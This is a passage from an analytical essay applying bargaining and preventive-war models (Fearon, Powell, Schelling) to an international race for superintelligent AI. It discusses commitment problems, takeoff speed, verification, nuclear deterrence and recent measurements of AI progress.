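Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50% to 70%, with c at 2 and δ at 0.9. The left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.02, so the declining state attacks. Fighting is worth 3 to it, and accepting is worth 1.9. So a takeoff can provoke an attack even if it gives the leader much less than a decisive advantage. The cost of war has little effect in this formula because it also weakens the declining state's bargaining position later. The rising state knows how much its rival wants to avoid fighting, and offers it less when war would be more costly.

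The formula works only if the rising state's later demand is no more than the whole prize. In the worked bargain, p₂ is 1, so the formula implies that the leader demands more than the whole prize. With a war cost of 4.5, it wrongly predicts an attack. In such cases one has to compare 5 − c with 1 directly, as above.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), put the argument in a simpler and more general form. Let F be what the trailing side can secure by fighting now, and L what the leader will be able to secure by force in the next period. Nobody will believe that the leader will later settle for less than L. With a stream worth 10, the trailing side therefore attacks if

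F > 1 + δ(10 − L).

In the worked bargain, L is 10, so the right side is just 1. A lower L lets the leader credibly offer more.

Powell also considered two very patient states that could fight a war that destroys a fraction d of the prize. If the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. A rise from 50% to 60% leads to war only if the war would destroy less than about 9% of the prize. A rise from 50% to 100% leads to war even if fighting would destroy nearly a third of it. Powell therefore concluded that large, rapid shifts in power are generally the dangerous ones.

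Powell's and Fearon's models can predict different outcomes from the same shift in power. If the rising state's chance of winning a war goes from 50% to 70% and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state keeps the peace in Powell's model but attacks in Fearon's. This is because the declining state makes the offers in Powell's model and keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting, while in Fearon's the rising state does. A leader would therefore face fewer attacks if its rival could count on it to share those savings.

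### The leader's confidence is its rival's motive

Fearon pointed out that the declining state in his model attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. His example was the war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of power over the price of oil. Similarly, the trailing side in an AI race may be sure that the leader will never harm its citizens and still prefer war to asking the leader's permission for everything that matters.

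He also noted that preventive war happens in his model partly because the two sides agree about their relative power. This is a problem for a confident leader. Suppose the leader has a chance q of taking off first, and whoever does gets the whole prize from the second period on. If the leader gives the trailing side the whole prize in the first period, waiting is worth 1 + 9(1 − q) to the trailing side, while fighting is still worth 3.

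| Leader's chance of being first (q) | Value of waiting to the trailing side | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.6 | waits |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | waits |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | attacks |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | attacks |
| 1 | 1 | attacks |

The trailing side attacks once it thinks the leader's AI has more than about a 78% chance of becoming decisive first. This probability, q, was the leader's best reason to wait when it was high, but a rival that believes the same estimate has its strongest reason to attack. A government that boasts to its voters about an unbeatable lead in AI is therefore also telling its rival that there is little time left to act.

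In this example, the leader would gain by giving up part of its lead. If its chance of being first is 90%, there is a war, which is worth about 3 to the leader. If it lowers that chance to 70%, it gets peace and a 70% chance at the later periods, which together are worth 6.3. But it would have to convince the trailing side that it had really slowed down, and it might reasonably worry about slowing down too much.

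### The argument applied to superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar reasoning against people who want the United States to race for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. Supporters of a race think that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that other governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. They conclude that China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished. Both countries might hope to keep such an attack limited, since the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

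Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize what ASI could do, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might conceal its progress, but a project with enormous data centres, power supplies and many researchers would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning themselves. Katzke and Futerman object that the race would then have to be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. This may overstate how close the race must be, since in the table above a 30% chance was enough to keep the trailing side waiting. But they are right that a leader cannot have both a commanding lead and a rival that thinks it could still win.

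Tight security creates a similar difficulty. If spies can steal the leader's work, the trailing side can keep up more easily and has less reason to attack. If they can't, it may conclude that force is its only option. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because players in a war game don't risk real destruction.

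Delaney reaches much the same conclusion by applying Fearon's theory directly. Governments usually keep treaties partly because other countries can punish them for cheating, for instance by cutting off trade. Delaney thinks a country that built ASI alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, which would let it ignore such punishments. On this view, other countries would much prefer accepting a foreign ASI to risking a nuclear war if they could be sure of keeping their independence and receiving a share of the new wealth.

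Two readers of the essay were unconvinced. One put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10% and expected governments to be just as sceptical. The other thought that foreign governments would see ASI mostly as a harmless commercial product, and that its military uses would grow slowly and attract little notice. If so, the trailing side might never see a moment when it had to act.

Karl Mueller of the think tank RAND suggests another reason for restraint in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). China's leaders might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. An attack would spoil that plan. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private American company. Mueller stresses, however, that leaders act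 on what they believe about the technology, whether or not it is true.

### How a leader that prefers to wait may strike first

A leader that would otherwise wait may strike if it expects an attack. In the earlier calculation, the leader had a 90% chance of winning and could get only 0.8 from a perfect strike. Suppose a surprise attack by the trailing side would reduce the leader's prospects from 0.9 to 0.3. If the leader thinks the chance of such an attack is more than one in six, waiting is worth less than 0.8 to it, so it should strike first. The trailing side can work this out too, which gives it another reason to attack soon.

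The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to, and so on.

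Schelling asked whether such fears could build on each other until two rational people attacked. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. Each side also has a chance P, known to both, of attacking by mistake or out of madness. Holding back is the better choice as long as P is less than 1 − h. If h is 0.5, a rational player does better to hold back when P is below 50%, but if h is 0.9, only when P is below 10%.

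Schelling found only two outcomes. When the chances on both sides are below the limit, the fears do not grow, because each player can see that the other has too little reason to attack. When either chance is above the limit, both players attack at once.

The gradual spiral appears when governments have to rely on imperfect warning systems. Schelling's example is a system that can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or a plane for a seagull. A frightened government demands less evidence before it hits back, which makes it more likely to start a war over a seagull. Its rival sees that the danger has grown and lowers its own standard too. A leader in AI could easily have such false alarms, because a fire in a data centre or the death of a senior researcher might be an accident or the start of an attack. Mueller expects many of the likely methods of attack, such as hacking and sabotage,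 to be hard to trace.

Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about this advantage, they did not worry much about it until late in the crisis. He thought the advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer deals would hold. For example, suppose a state has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first but only a 30% chance if its rival does. No peaceful division will hold unless the two sides' costs of war add up to at least 40% of the prize's value. In an AI race, then, the trailing side's decline seems more likely than fear of a surprise attack to start a crisis, but that fear could make the crisis much harder to stop.

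### What the leader can do short of attacking

The leader can protect its project. In the worked bargain, the trailing side could expect to win half of the stream by fighting. If better defences cut this to a quarter, fighting would be worth only 0.5, and the trailing side would accept the leader's offer of 1. Mueller lists defences such as concealment, stronger buildings, better computer security and spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. He warns that the leader has to pay for most of this in advance, and that an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains. Defences also take time to build, and a rival that sees them going up may attack before they are finished.

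Dispersing the project makes it harder to destroy in a single raid. But Katzke and Futerman note that strict security against spies tends to push the work into one place, where a single attack could do more damage. The leader therefore has to decide whether theft or attack is the greater danger. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour making the whole AI industry more resilient, whatever course the race takes. An advantage is that the leader needs no promise from anyone to do this.

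If the leader hurries, the trailing side has less time to prepare an attack, but it also learns that it must attack soon or not at all. If the leader slows down, the trailing side has better prospects and more time to negotiate. It could also use that time to overtake the leader, so the leader would want to see the trailing side slow down as well.

The leader can also try to be less frightening. Schelling compared two rivals to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. By the same logic, a state may benefit from improving its enemy's warning system, or from visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. An AI leader might give up weapons useful mainly for a sudden strike on its rival's data centres, or warn the rival before a test that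 could look like an attack.

Mueller mentions a more drastic form of reassurance, in which the leader deliberately leaves its AI infrastructure open to attack. This might work because, in the models above, the trailing side attacks now because it will be unable to later. If it were sure it could still attack next year, it could wait. But a vulnerable leader is also a tempting target, and the leader could use its new AI to remove the vulnerability after takeoff. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines several of these ideas, proposing mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

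### Sharing the benefits

The most obvious offer is a share of the wealth, but it does the least to solve the commitment problem because the leader could stop paying after takeoff. A treaty would not help much if no other country could enforce it, and shares in the leader's AI companies would keep their value only if the leader's courts protected the trailing side's ownership.

The leader could give the trailing side something lasting in advance. Fearon saw a precedent in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack it. That worked because territory was a source of military power. Land or gold would give the trailing side little protection against a state with a decisive advantage. The trailing side would need a source of power that remained useful after takeoff, which probably means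 AI itself, including models, chips and the knowledge to use them. The leader cannot easily take back an AI system once the trailing side has its own working copy.

Giving the trailing side the leader's best model would solve the trailing side's problem, but the leader would then have to worry about what its rival would do with the model. Finland had a similar worry in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press them for more, and the Soviet Union went to war. Sharing is safer in small steps. In a model by Fearon that Powell discusses, two states bargaining over strategic territory never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, but they may fight if one concession makes a large difference. So if AI improves gradually, the leader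 might be able to share its progress month by month. If one last discovery decides everything, as Yudkowsky expected, the leader would at some point have to hand over everything or nothing.

### Joint projects and shared control

In a joint project, both sides would build the system together and get it at the same moment, so there would be no trailing side to start a war. Whether the arrangement would still bind the leader after takeoff would depend on how the project was set up. If each partner had its own copy of the system, its own computers and staff who knew how to run it, neither could easily shut the other out. If the machines were all in one country and the foreign partner had only some seats on the board, the host could shut that partner out by expelling its board members.

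Both partners would also have to put their best work into the project, and, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 story, neither could be sure that the other was doing so. A secret side project would be especially tempting if the joint work had brought everyone close to takeoff, because a partner would need only a little more progress to win. The partners would therefore need to inspect each other's laboratories as well as share one.

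They might instead agree to let one country host the system but require every partner's consent before anyone used it. The physical and technical locks enforcing that rule matter more than the treaty, because the host has the building, the engineers and the power supply, and may be able to make a second copy. It could also ask the AI to help it bypass the locks.

It may also be unclear who would be making the promise. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of an ASI would have an overwhelming advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup much easier. A foreign government would therefore have to trust whoever controlled the ASI, and that might not be the president who signed the agreement.

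Delaney suggests building the restraint into the AI. If the system refused to help its owners overpower other nations, it would matter less if they later changed their minds. This seems the best way to make the leader's promise believable, because the restraint would take effect when the leader became powerful. The trailing side would still need evidence that the AI would refuse under pressure, that the leader could not retrain it, and that the leader had no other, more obedient version. Getting that evidence would probably require deep access to the leader's AI, its most valuable secret, before takeoff.

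Delaney also suggests that AI might make lie detection much more reliable, so that political leaders could prove they meant to keep their treaties. This would help if the trailing side mainly suspected bad faith. It would help less with Fearon's problem, in which a leading side that sincerely means to keep a treaty is tempted to break it once it has more power. A politician who passed the test might also lose the next election, and their successor might not keep the treaty.

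### Limits that both sides can check

The main attraction of a verified agreement not to build ASI is that the two sides would not need a promise that held after takeoff, because there would be no takeoff. Each side could still respond if the other cheated, as long as it found out in time.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such an agreement. They describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would prefer to hold back if the other did, but would race if the other raced. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a side should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine. Even very imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

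But the result depends on giving the lone racer a payoff of only 2. Katzke and Futerman think this is reasonable because racing risks a war, an uncontrollable AI and the end of democracy at home. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly concludes that shared risks such as misuse or misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation. A government confident of winning and of controlling its AI might instead put the payoff at 12. It would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both sides race although both would be better off if neither did. The leader has the most reason for such confidence, so it may be the hardest party to persuade not to race.

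People also disagree about whether inspections would work. Katzke and Futerman expect an ASI project to need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and to be fairly easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are much more pessimistic about inspecting AI in general. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that AI's military and civilian uses are so similar and closely connected that inspectors would have to pry into military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military systems recognizably different from civilian ones.

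ASI may be easier to police than AI as a whole, but as Delaney points out, a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the computers inside are training an office assistant or a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that policing would get harder if developers learned to train a superintelligence with much less computing power, or across many scattered sites. If a government could cheat undetected until it was a few weeks from takeoff, its rival would face the same choice as in the worked bargain, with even less time to decide.

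### A deterrent that survives takeoff

Nuclear weapons may already give the trailing side a way to constrain the leader after takeoff. In another chapter of the same collection, Fearon explains why he doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome them. To disarm a well-prepared enemy, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or move its submarines into inland lakes. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because an enemy might smuggle a bomb into a city.

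If Fearon is right, the trailing side would keep some bargaining power. In the worked bargain, if its nuclear weapons guaranteed it slightly more than 0.3 of the prize in every later period, it would have no need to attack, even if the leader broke every promise. But it could not use nuclear threats to get a share of everything. Fearon thinks such threats work best on the matters a state cares about most, such as its own survival. They might stop the leader from conquering a rival but not from dominating world trade.

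Nuclear weapons prevent a war over AI only if the trailing side expects them to keep working. So a leader that wants to wait in peace has reason to avoid anything that seems to threaten its rival's deterrent, such as a new missile shield or better ways to track submarines. It might even help the rival protect its command systems from hackers. The leader would have to give up some of the supremacy that made winning the race so attractive. But in the worked bargain, it can give up 0.3 of the prize in every period and still get more than twice what it would get from a war.

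## How does the speed of takeoff change the choice?

In the worked bargaining example, the trailing side had a full period to attack before the leader's AI took off. A real government might have years, or it might learn of the takeoff only after it was over, depending on how fast the takeoff is and how early it finds out.

### The window for attack

The *window for attack* runs from when a rival learns that a takeoff is near or under way until an attack can no longer stop it. An attack can work only if the rival can decide to attack and carry it out within that window.

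Suppose a government needs two weeks to decide and four weeks to prepare and carry out a strike, or 42 days in all. Suppose also that nobody can stop the leader once its takeoff is complete.

| Length of takeoff | Latest moment at which the rival can learn of it and still be in time |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 40 days before it begins |
| 6 months | about four and a half months after it begins |
| 3 years | nearly 2 years and 11 months after it begins |

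If the takeoff lasts two days, the rival has to start preparing its attack based on a forecast, whereas in a three-year takeoff it can watch for most of that time before it has to choose.

Both sides can change these numbers. A government with missiles on alert and standing orders might cut its response time from 42 days to a few hours. It could then respond even to a two-day takeoff, though it would have little time to check whether the alarm was false. The leader can copy its AI to hidden computers, so that bombing the original data centre would achieve little. The trailing side may therefore lose its chance to stop the leader well before the leader has a decisive advantage.

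The words "fast" and "slow" can mislead because writers define them differently. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Many later writers call a takeoff of a few years "slow" or "soft", though that may be less time than a government needs to build an aircraft carrier.

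### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

Shulman and Armstrong argued that faster research multiplies a lead. If AI makes research twenty times faster, a leader whose takeoff begins three months before its rival's will be ahead by five years of research at the old pace when the rival's takeoff starts. They also thought that a large enough speed-up would let the leader secure a monopoly with far fewer deaths than it would have taken for the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1949.

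But if the rival's research speeds up as much as the leader's did, the rival will have everything the leader has now in another three months. The leader must turn its five years of extra research into usable power quickly, and some of that work may not speed up. Say a new weapon normally takes five years to design and another five to build and test. Research at twenty times the speed cuts the design time to three months, but building and testing still take five years. The rival, starting three months later, can have the same weapon three months after the leader does. A short lead is much more useful for things the leader can make and use at once, such as software for breaking into the rival's computers.

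Yudkowsky's 2008 story of a one-day lead avoided this problem by assuming machines that could build almost anything on the spot. In a variant that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, one state finds a way to make its simulated researchers think 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else does. The researchers already run at ten thousand times human speed, so fifty minutes gives them almost a year of research. The improvement adds about half a year more, in which they find further improvements of the same kind. Yudkowsky observed that a 50% better laboratory battery is a minor news item today because somebody still has to build the factory. He also granted that if the first simulated researchers ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would give their owner no special advantage unless some trick made them smarter.

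### Would anyone get that far ahead?

Yudkowsky expected a real lead to grow very fast. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his prediction of a local jump in capability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hanson expected new methods to spread through the economy as they had after earlier inventions, and gave the example of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never came close to dominating anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, a leader that isolates itself to protect its secrets will miss most of the progress.

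Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a position between these two in a 2018 essay, where he expected weaker AI to transform the world before the most powerful systems arrived. He defined a slow takeoff, in a passage AI Impacts quotes, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which foreign governments would notice. On this view, the trailing side gets years of warning and will probably have strong AI of its own by the end of the takeoff.

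Yudkowsky objected that an earlier system can contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, share most of our brain design but have built nothing like a power station. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Even a gradual takeoff could be short. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It becomes far better than people within another year. A government that needs 42 days to attack would have many chances in those four years, although it might not know which was its last.

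Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a gradual takeoff can still produce a decisive advantage. He thought a technological lead of 30 years had probably been enough for domination during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes everything go ten to a hundred times faster, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are common.

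He later withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had assumed that a project with a three-year lead could probably keep it for the few years of the takeoff. But suppose the lead consists of 36 secret ideas and rivals discover twelve a year. They would need three years to catch up. If their research became ten times faster, they would need less than four months, and the leader would have to hold 360 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

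Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Discoveries that everyone can use are like a strong wind pushing both cars. If most of the leader's acceleration comes from them, the distance grows only a little and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. A leader can avoid this by producing a large share of the progress itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share.

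One reader asked whether domination might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. The lead in ideas seems to determine how much better the leader's weapons could be, and the lead in time how long the leader has to build and use them before the rival catches up. In the earlier example, the leader would have weapons five years ahead of its rival's only if it could build them within about three months.

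Another reader pointed out that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but wasn't sure it would be enough. It may help a state more than a company. Christiano doubted that a company could take over, but agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would happen sooner if progress accelerated.

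### What a fast takeoff does to the danger

A fast takeoff protects the leader once it has begun. If the AI goes from human ability to far beyond it in two days, most governments will not have decided how to respond by the time it finishes. But a rival that understands this will know it must attack earlier, on much weaker evidence, or not at all.

Suppose the trailing side would lose 1 if the leader's takeoff went ahead and 0.4 in a war, and that its strike would certainly work. It should attack if it thinks the chance that the takeoff is coming is above 40%. A few months into a slow takeoff, it may be 90% sure, and attack. Forty days before a very fast one, its intelligence may support an estimate of only 20%, so it holds back and loses. But if it would lose only 0.1 in a war, it should attack even at 20%. If that estimate is accurate, four out of five such wars will be over a takeoff that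 was not about to happen. A fast takeoff therefore makes the leader safer from a cautious rival, but a rival that expects to lose little in a war may attack any project that looks advanced.

The leader's choice changes too, because in a fast takeoff being first matters a great deal, even by a day. Suppose the leader expects to finish one month before its rival, but the true gap could easily be six months longer or shorter (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months). The leader then has only about a 57% chance of being first. In the earlier model, if the losses from war equal a fifth of what is at stake and a strike would work perfectly, waiting is better only when that chance is above 80%, so this leader should attack. It would need an expected lead of about five months for waiting to be better. With an expected lead of a year, it would have a 98% chance of being first,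 and waiting would clearly be better.

If takeoff is slow, coming second by a month may be almost as good as coming first. If second place is worth 60% as much as first, the break-even point falls to 50%, as in the earlier example, and even the leader with a 57% chance should wait. So expecting to become decisive first is a good reason to wait if the lead is large compared with the uncertainty about it. The situation is much more dangerous for both sides when a government has only a narrow lead and believes takeoff will be very fast.

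### What a slow takeoff allows

A slow takeoff gives the trailing side time to copy the leader's methods, buy or build more chips, and negotiate. It also keeps an attack possible for longer, which can make attacking less urgent.

Powell's model of bargaining between patient states shows how much the extra time can help. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war will rise from 50% to 100% during the takeoff, a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are dividing, and governments need three months to agree on each new division. With these numbers, the trailing side attacks only if the leader's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 points before the next agreement. If the takeoff lasts three months, the whole 50-point rise comes before the next agreement, so the trailing side attacks. If it lasts fifteen months and the leader gains ten points in each three-month round, the trailing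 side prefers a new agreement every time.

A slow takeoff leaves room for bargaining only if the gains arrive evenly. If the leader's chance of winning rises by 10 points over the first year and by 40 in the last three months, the trailing side will attack before those three months begin. A takeoff can therefore be slow for most of its course and still be as dangerous as a fast one at the end. The trailing side must also be able to see how far the leader has come, since it cannot bargain over gains it doesn't know about.

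Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024) gives other reasons fast change could make war more likely. States would have more new secrets about their technology, of the kind Fearon thought could cause wars. Leaders would have no similar cases to learn from and might hold out for better terms than they could get. Cotton-Barratt also thought a state with a clear lead might attack if new weapons favoured the attacker so strongly that even a weaker rival could soon do great damage. Then being far ahead would be less of a reason to wait.

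AI might help governments inspect each other's projects or find acceptable terms, but Cotton-Barratt expected the danger of war to grow before such tools were good enough and trusted enough to use. He thought a lasting slowdown would reduce that danger, but a temporary pause could increase it by making progress more explosive afterwards, especially if some states kept working in secret. A well-timed pause might still help if governments used it to reach a common understanding of their situation.

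In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo puts his median estimate for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. He now favours about a decade of slower, more transparent development instead. This would give governments many more chances to revise their agreements, as long as nobody broke away.

### The pace of AI in late 2026

Recent measurements suggest that AI is improving quickly enough for a lead of a few months to matter. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks, and that public models have reached up to 27 hours. If the whole field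 is following that trend, the best model of a developer three months behind the leader would have a horizon of about 15 hours, and that of a developer a year behind would have a horizon of less than three hours.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times that METR uses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error shared by all the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The ratio of a leader's time horizon to a follower's depends only on the doubling time, so it is better supported than the 27-hour figure.

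Another measure is *pretraining loss*, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 of its models on some of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

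These figures illustrate Kokotajlo's correction. A developer whose loss was 0.022 higher than OpenAI's was a year behind at the old pace, but is only about seven weeks behind at the new pace if it has sped up as much as OpenAI has. Otherwise, the difference in loss will keep growing.

The acceleration may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research with much more computing power. The sharp fall would then reflect one-time catching up rather than AI speeding up AI research. A rival that mistook it for the start of a takeoff might attack needlessly.

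Some more direct evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that an earlier METR study found AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. At that rate, a three-month lead would amount to six months of ordinary progress, far less than the five years in the example above.

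The gains are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that needs more judgment, its staff considered none of the results useful. A country whose AI excels at programming might gain an advantage in hacking long before it gained one in planning a war.

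An outsider would find it hard to tell how far a takeoff has progressed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the assessment was published. METR and Anthropic's own researchers had seen that evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret it. A foreign government would usually know less, so its opportunity to attack might come late.

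Companies can open the window earlier by publishing more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the loss figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki published them anyway because he wanted AI companies to agree on limits that none would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's figures and warned, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that loss leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A government that watched only the loss could therefore miss an important advance. Both sets of figures come from American companies, so they don't show how far behind Chinese developers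 are.

### Does a faster AI programme mean greater military power?

None of these measurements tests a weapon. A model that completes 27-hour programming tasks may help its owner design better missiles or find enemy submarines, but the time horizon doesn't measure how much it would help. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, argues that who builds AGI first matters less than whether AGI defeats nuclear deterrence.

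The researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani share Fearon's doubt that it will. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives their example of an AI-assisted first strike that is 95% effective. If the victim had 600 warheads, 30 would survive, enough to destroy many cities. Rodriguez reports that they also make Fearon's point that nobody can rehearse such a strike on the real target. Research at twenty times the normal speed might produce much better simulations, but it would not remove that difficulty. A trailing side that trusts its nuclear weapons has less reason to start a war because of a 20% estimate.

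## What if both sides expect to be first, or one of them is wrong?

A leader's reason to wait depends on its forecast of which side's AI will become decisive first, and its rival's forecast may differ. Each government knows its own country's laboratories fairly well but knows less about the other's, so either may be badly wrong about who is ahead.

### Pairs of forecasts

Suppose that in a war each side would lose a fifth of what is at stake, and that a strike would halve the attacker's risk of losing the race. By the inequality e(1 − q) > C, a side should then attack if it puts its own chance of being first below 60%. The two sides' estimates of their own chances may not add up to 100%, although the true chances do when there are only two racers.

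| Forecasts | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expects to be first | 0.7 | 0.7 | both wait |
| Both expect A to be first | 0.7 | 0.3 | B attacks |
| Both expect B to be first | 0.3 | 0.7 | A attacks |
| Each expects to be second | 0.3 | 0.3 | both attack |
| Both think the race is even | 0.5 | 0.5 | both attack |

The last row may be surprising, because neither side fears being behind. But each has a 50% risk of losing, and a strike would reduce that risk by 25 points, which outweighs its downside of 20.

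If both forecasts were accurate, at least one side would attack here, because at least one side's chance of being first must be 50% or less. Two well-informed rivals will both wait only if the war cost, C, is at least half of e, or 0.25 in this example. If C is lower, both will wait only if at least one overestimates its chances. Here the two estimates must add up to at least 120%, so the combined overestimate must be at least 20 points.

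These figures leave out concessions, which might satisfy the trailing side, and the fear of a surprise attack, which might push a confident side into striking first. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that a side that thinks it will probably win may still strike to bring its chance of losing as close to zero as possible. In the example, a government that puts its chance of being first at 55% should still attack.

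A rival may also have no forecast, because it isn't trying to win. In early 2025, Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one major priority among many and seemed interested mostly in particular applications. Such a government might wait even if it knew it was behind. It could change its mind if it came to believe that first place is decisive, even if who was ahead hadn't changed.

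### Optimism about a fight and optimism about a race

Scholars of war usually see danger when both sides are confident of winning. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two sides disagree about their relative strength. A state won't accept a settlement worth less than what it expects to gain by fighting, so if both sides expect to win easily, there may be no settlement that both will accept.

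Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* shows how optimism on both sides can lead rational governments to war. One state offers another a share of a prize worth 1, without knowing whether the other is strong or weak. Suppose a strong opponent would win a war 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong opponent will accept no less than 0.6, but a weak one will accept 0.2. The first state can offer 0.6 and be certain of peace, or offer 0.2 and risk war. It does better with the low offer if it thinks the chance of facing a strong opponent is below two-thirds. War occurs only when the first state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and the second, being strong, also has good reason for optimism.

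Fey and Ramsay objected in *Mutual Optimism and War* that such confidence should not last. A rival's clear willingness to fight is evidence that it is stronger than expected, so both sides should revise their estimates before the fighting starts. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this conclusion depends on the unrealistic assumption that either side can impose peace terms on an opponent that would rather fight. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, historical work by Bas and Schub used secret alliances as a measure of hidden strength, since a state that doesn't know about its opponent's allies will underestimate that opponent. They argued that this false confidence makes conflict more likely.

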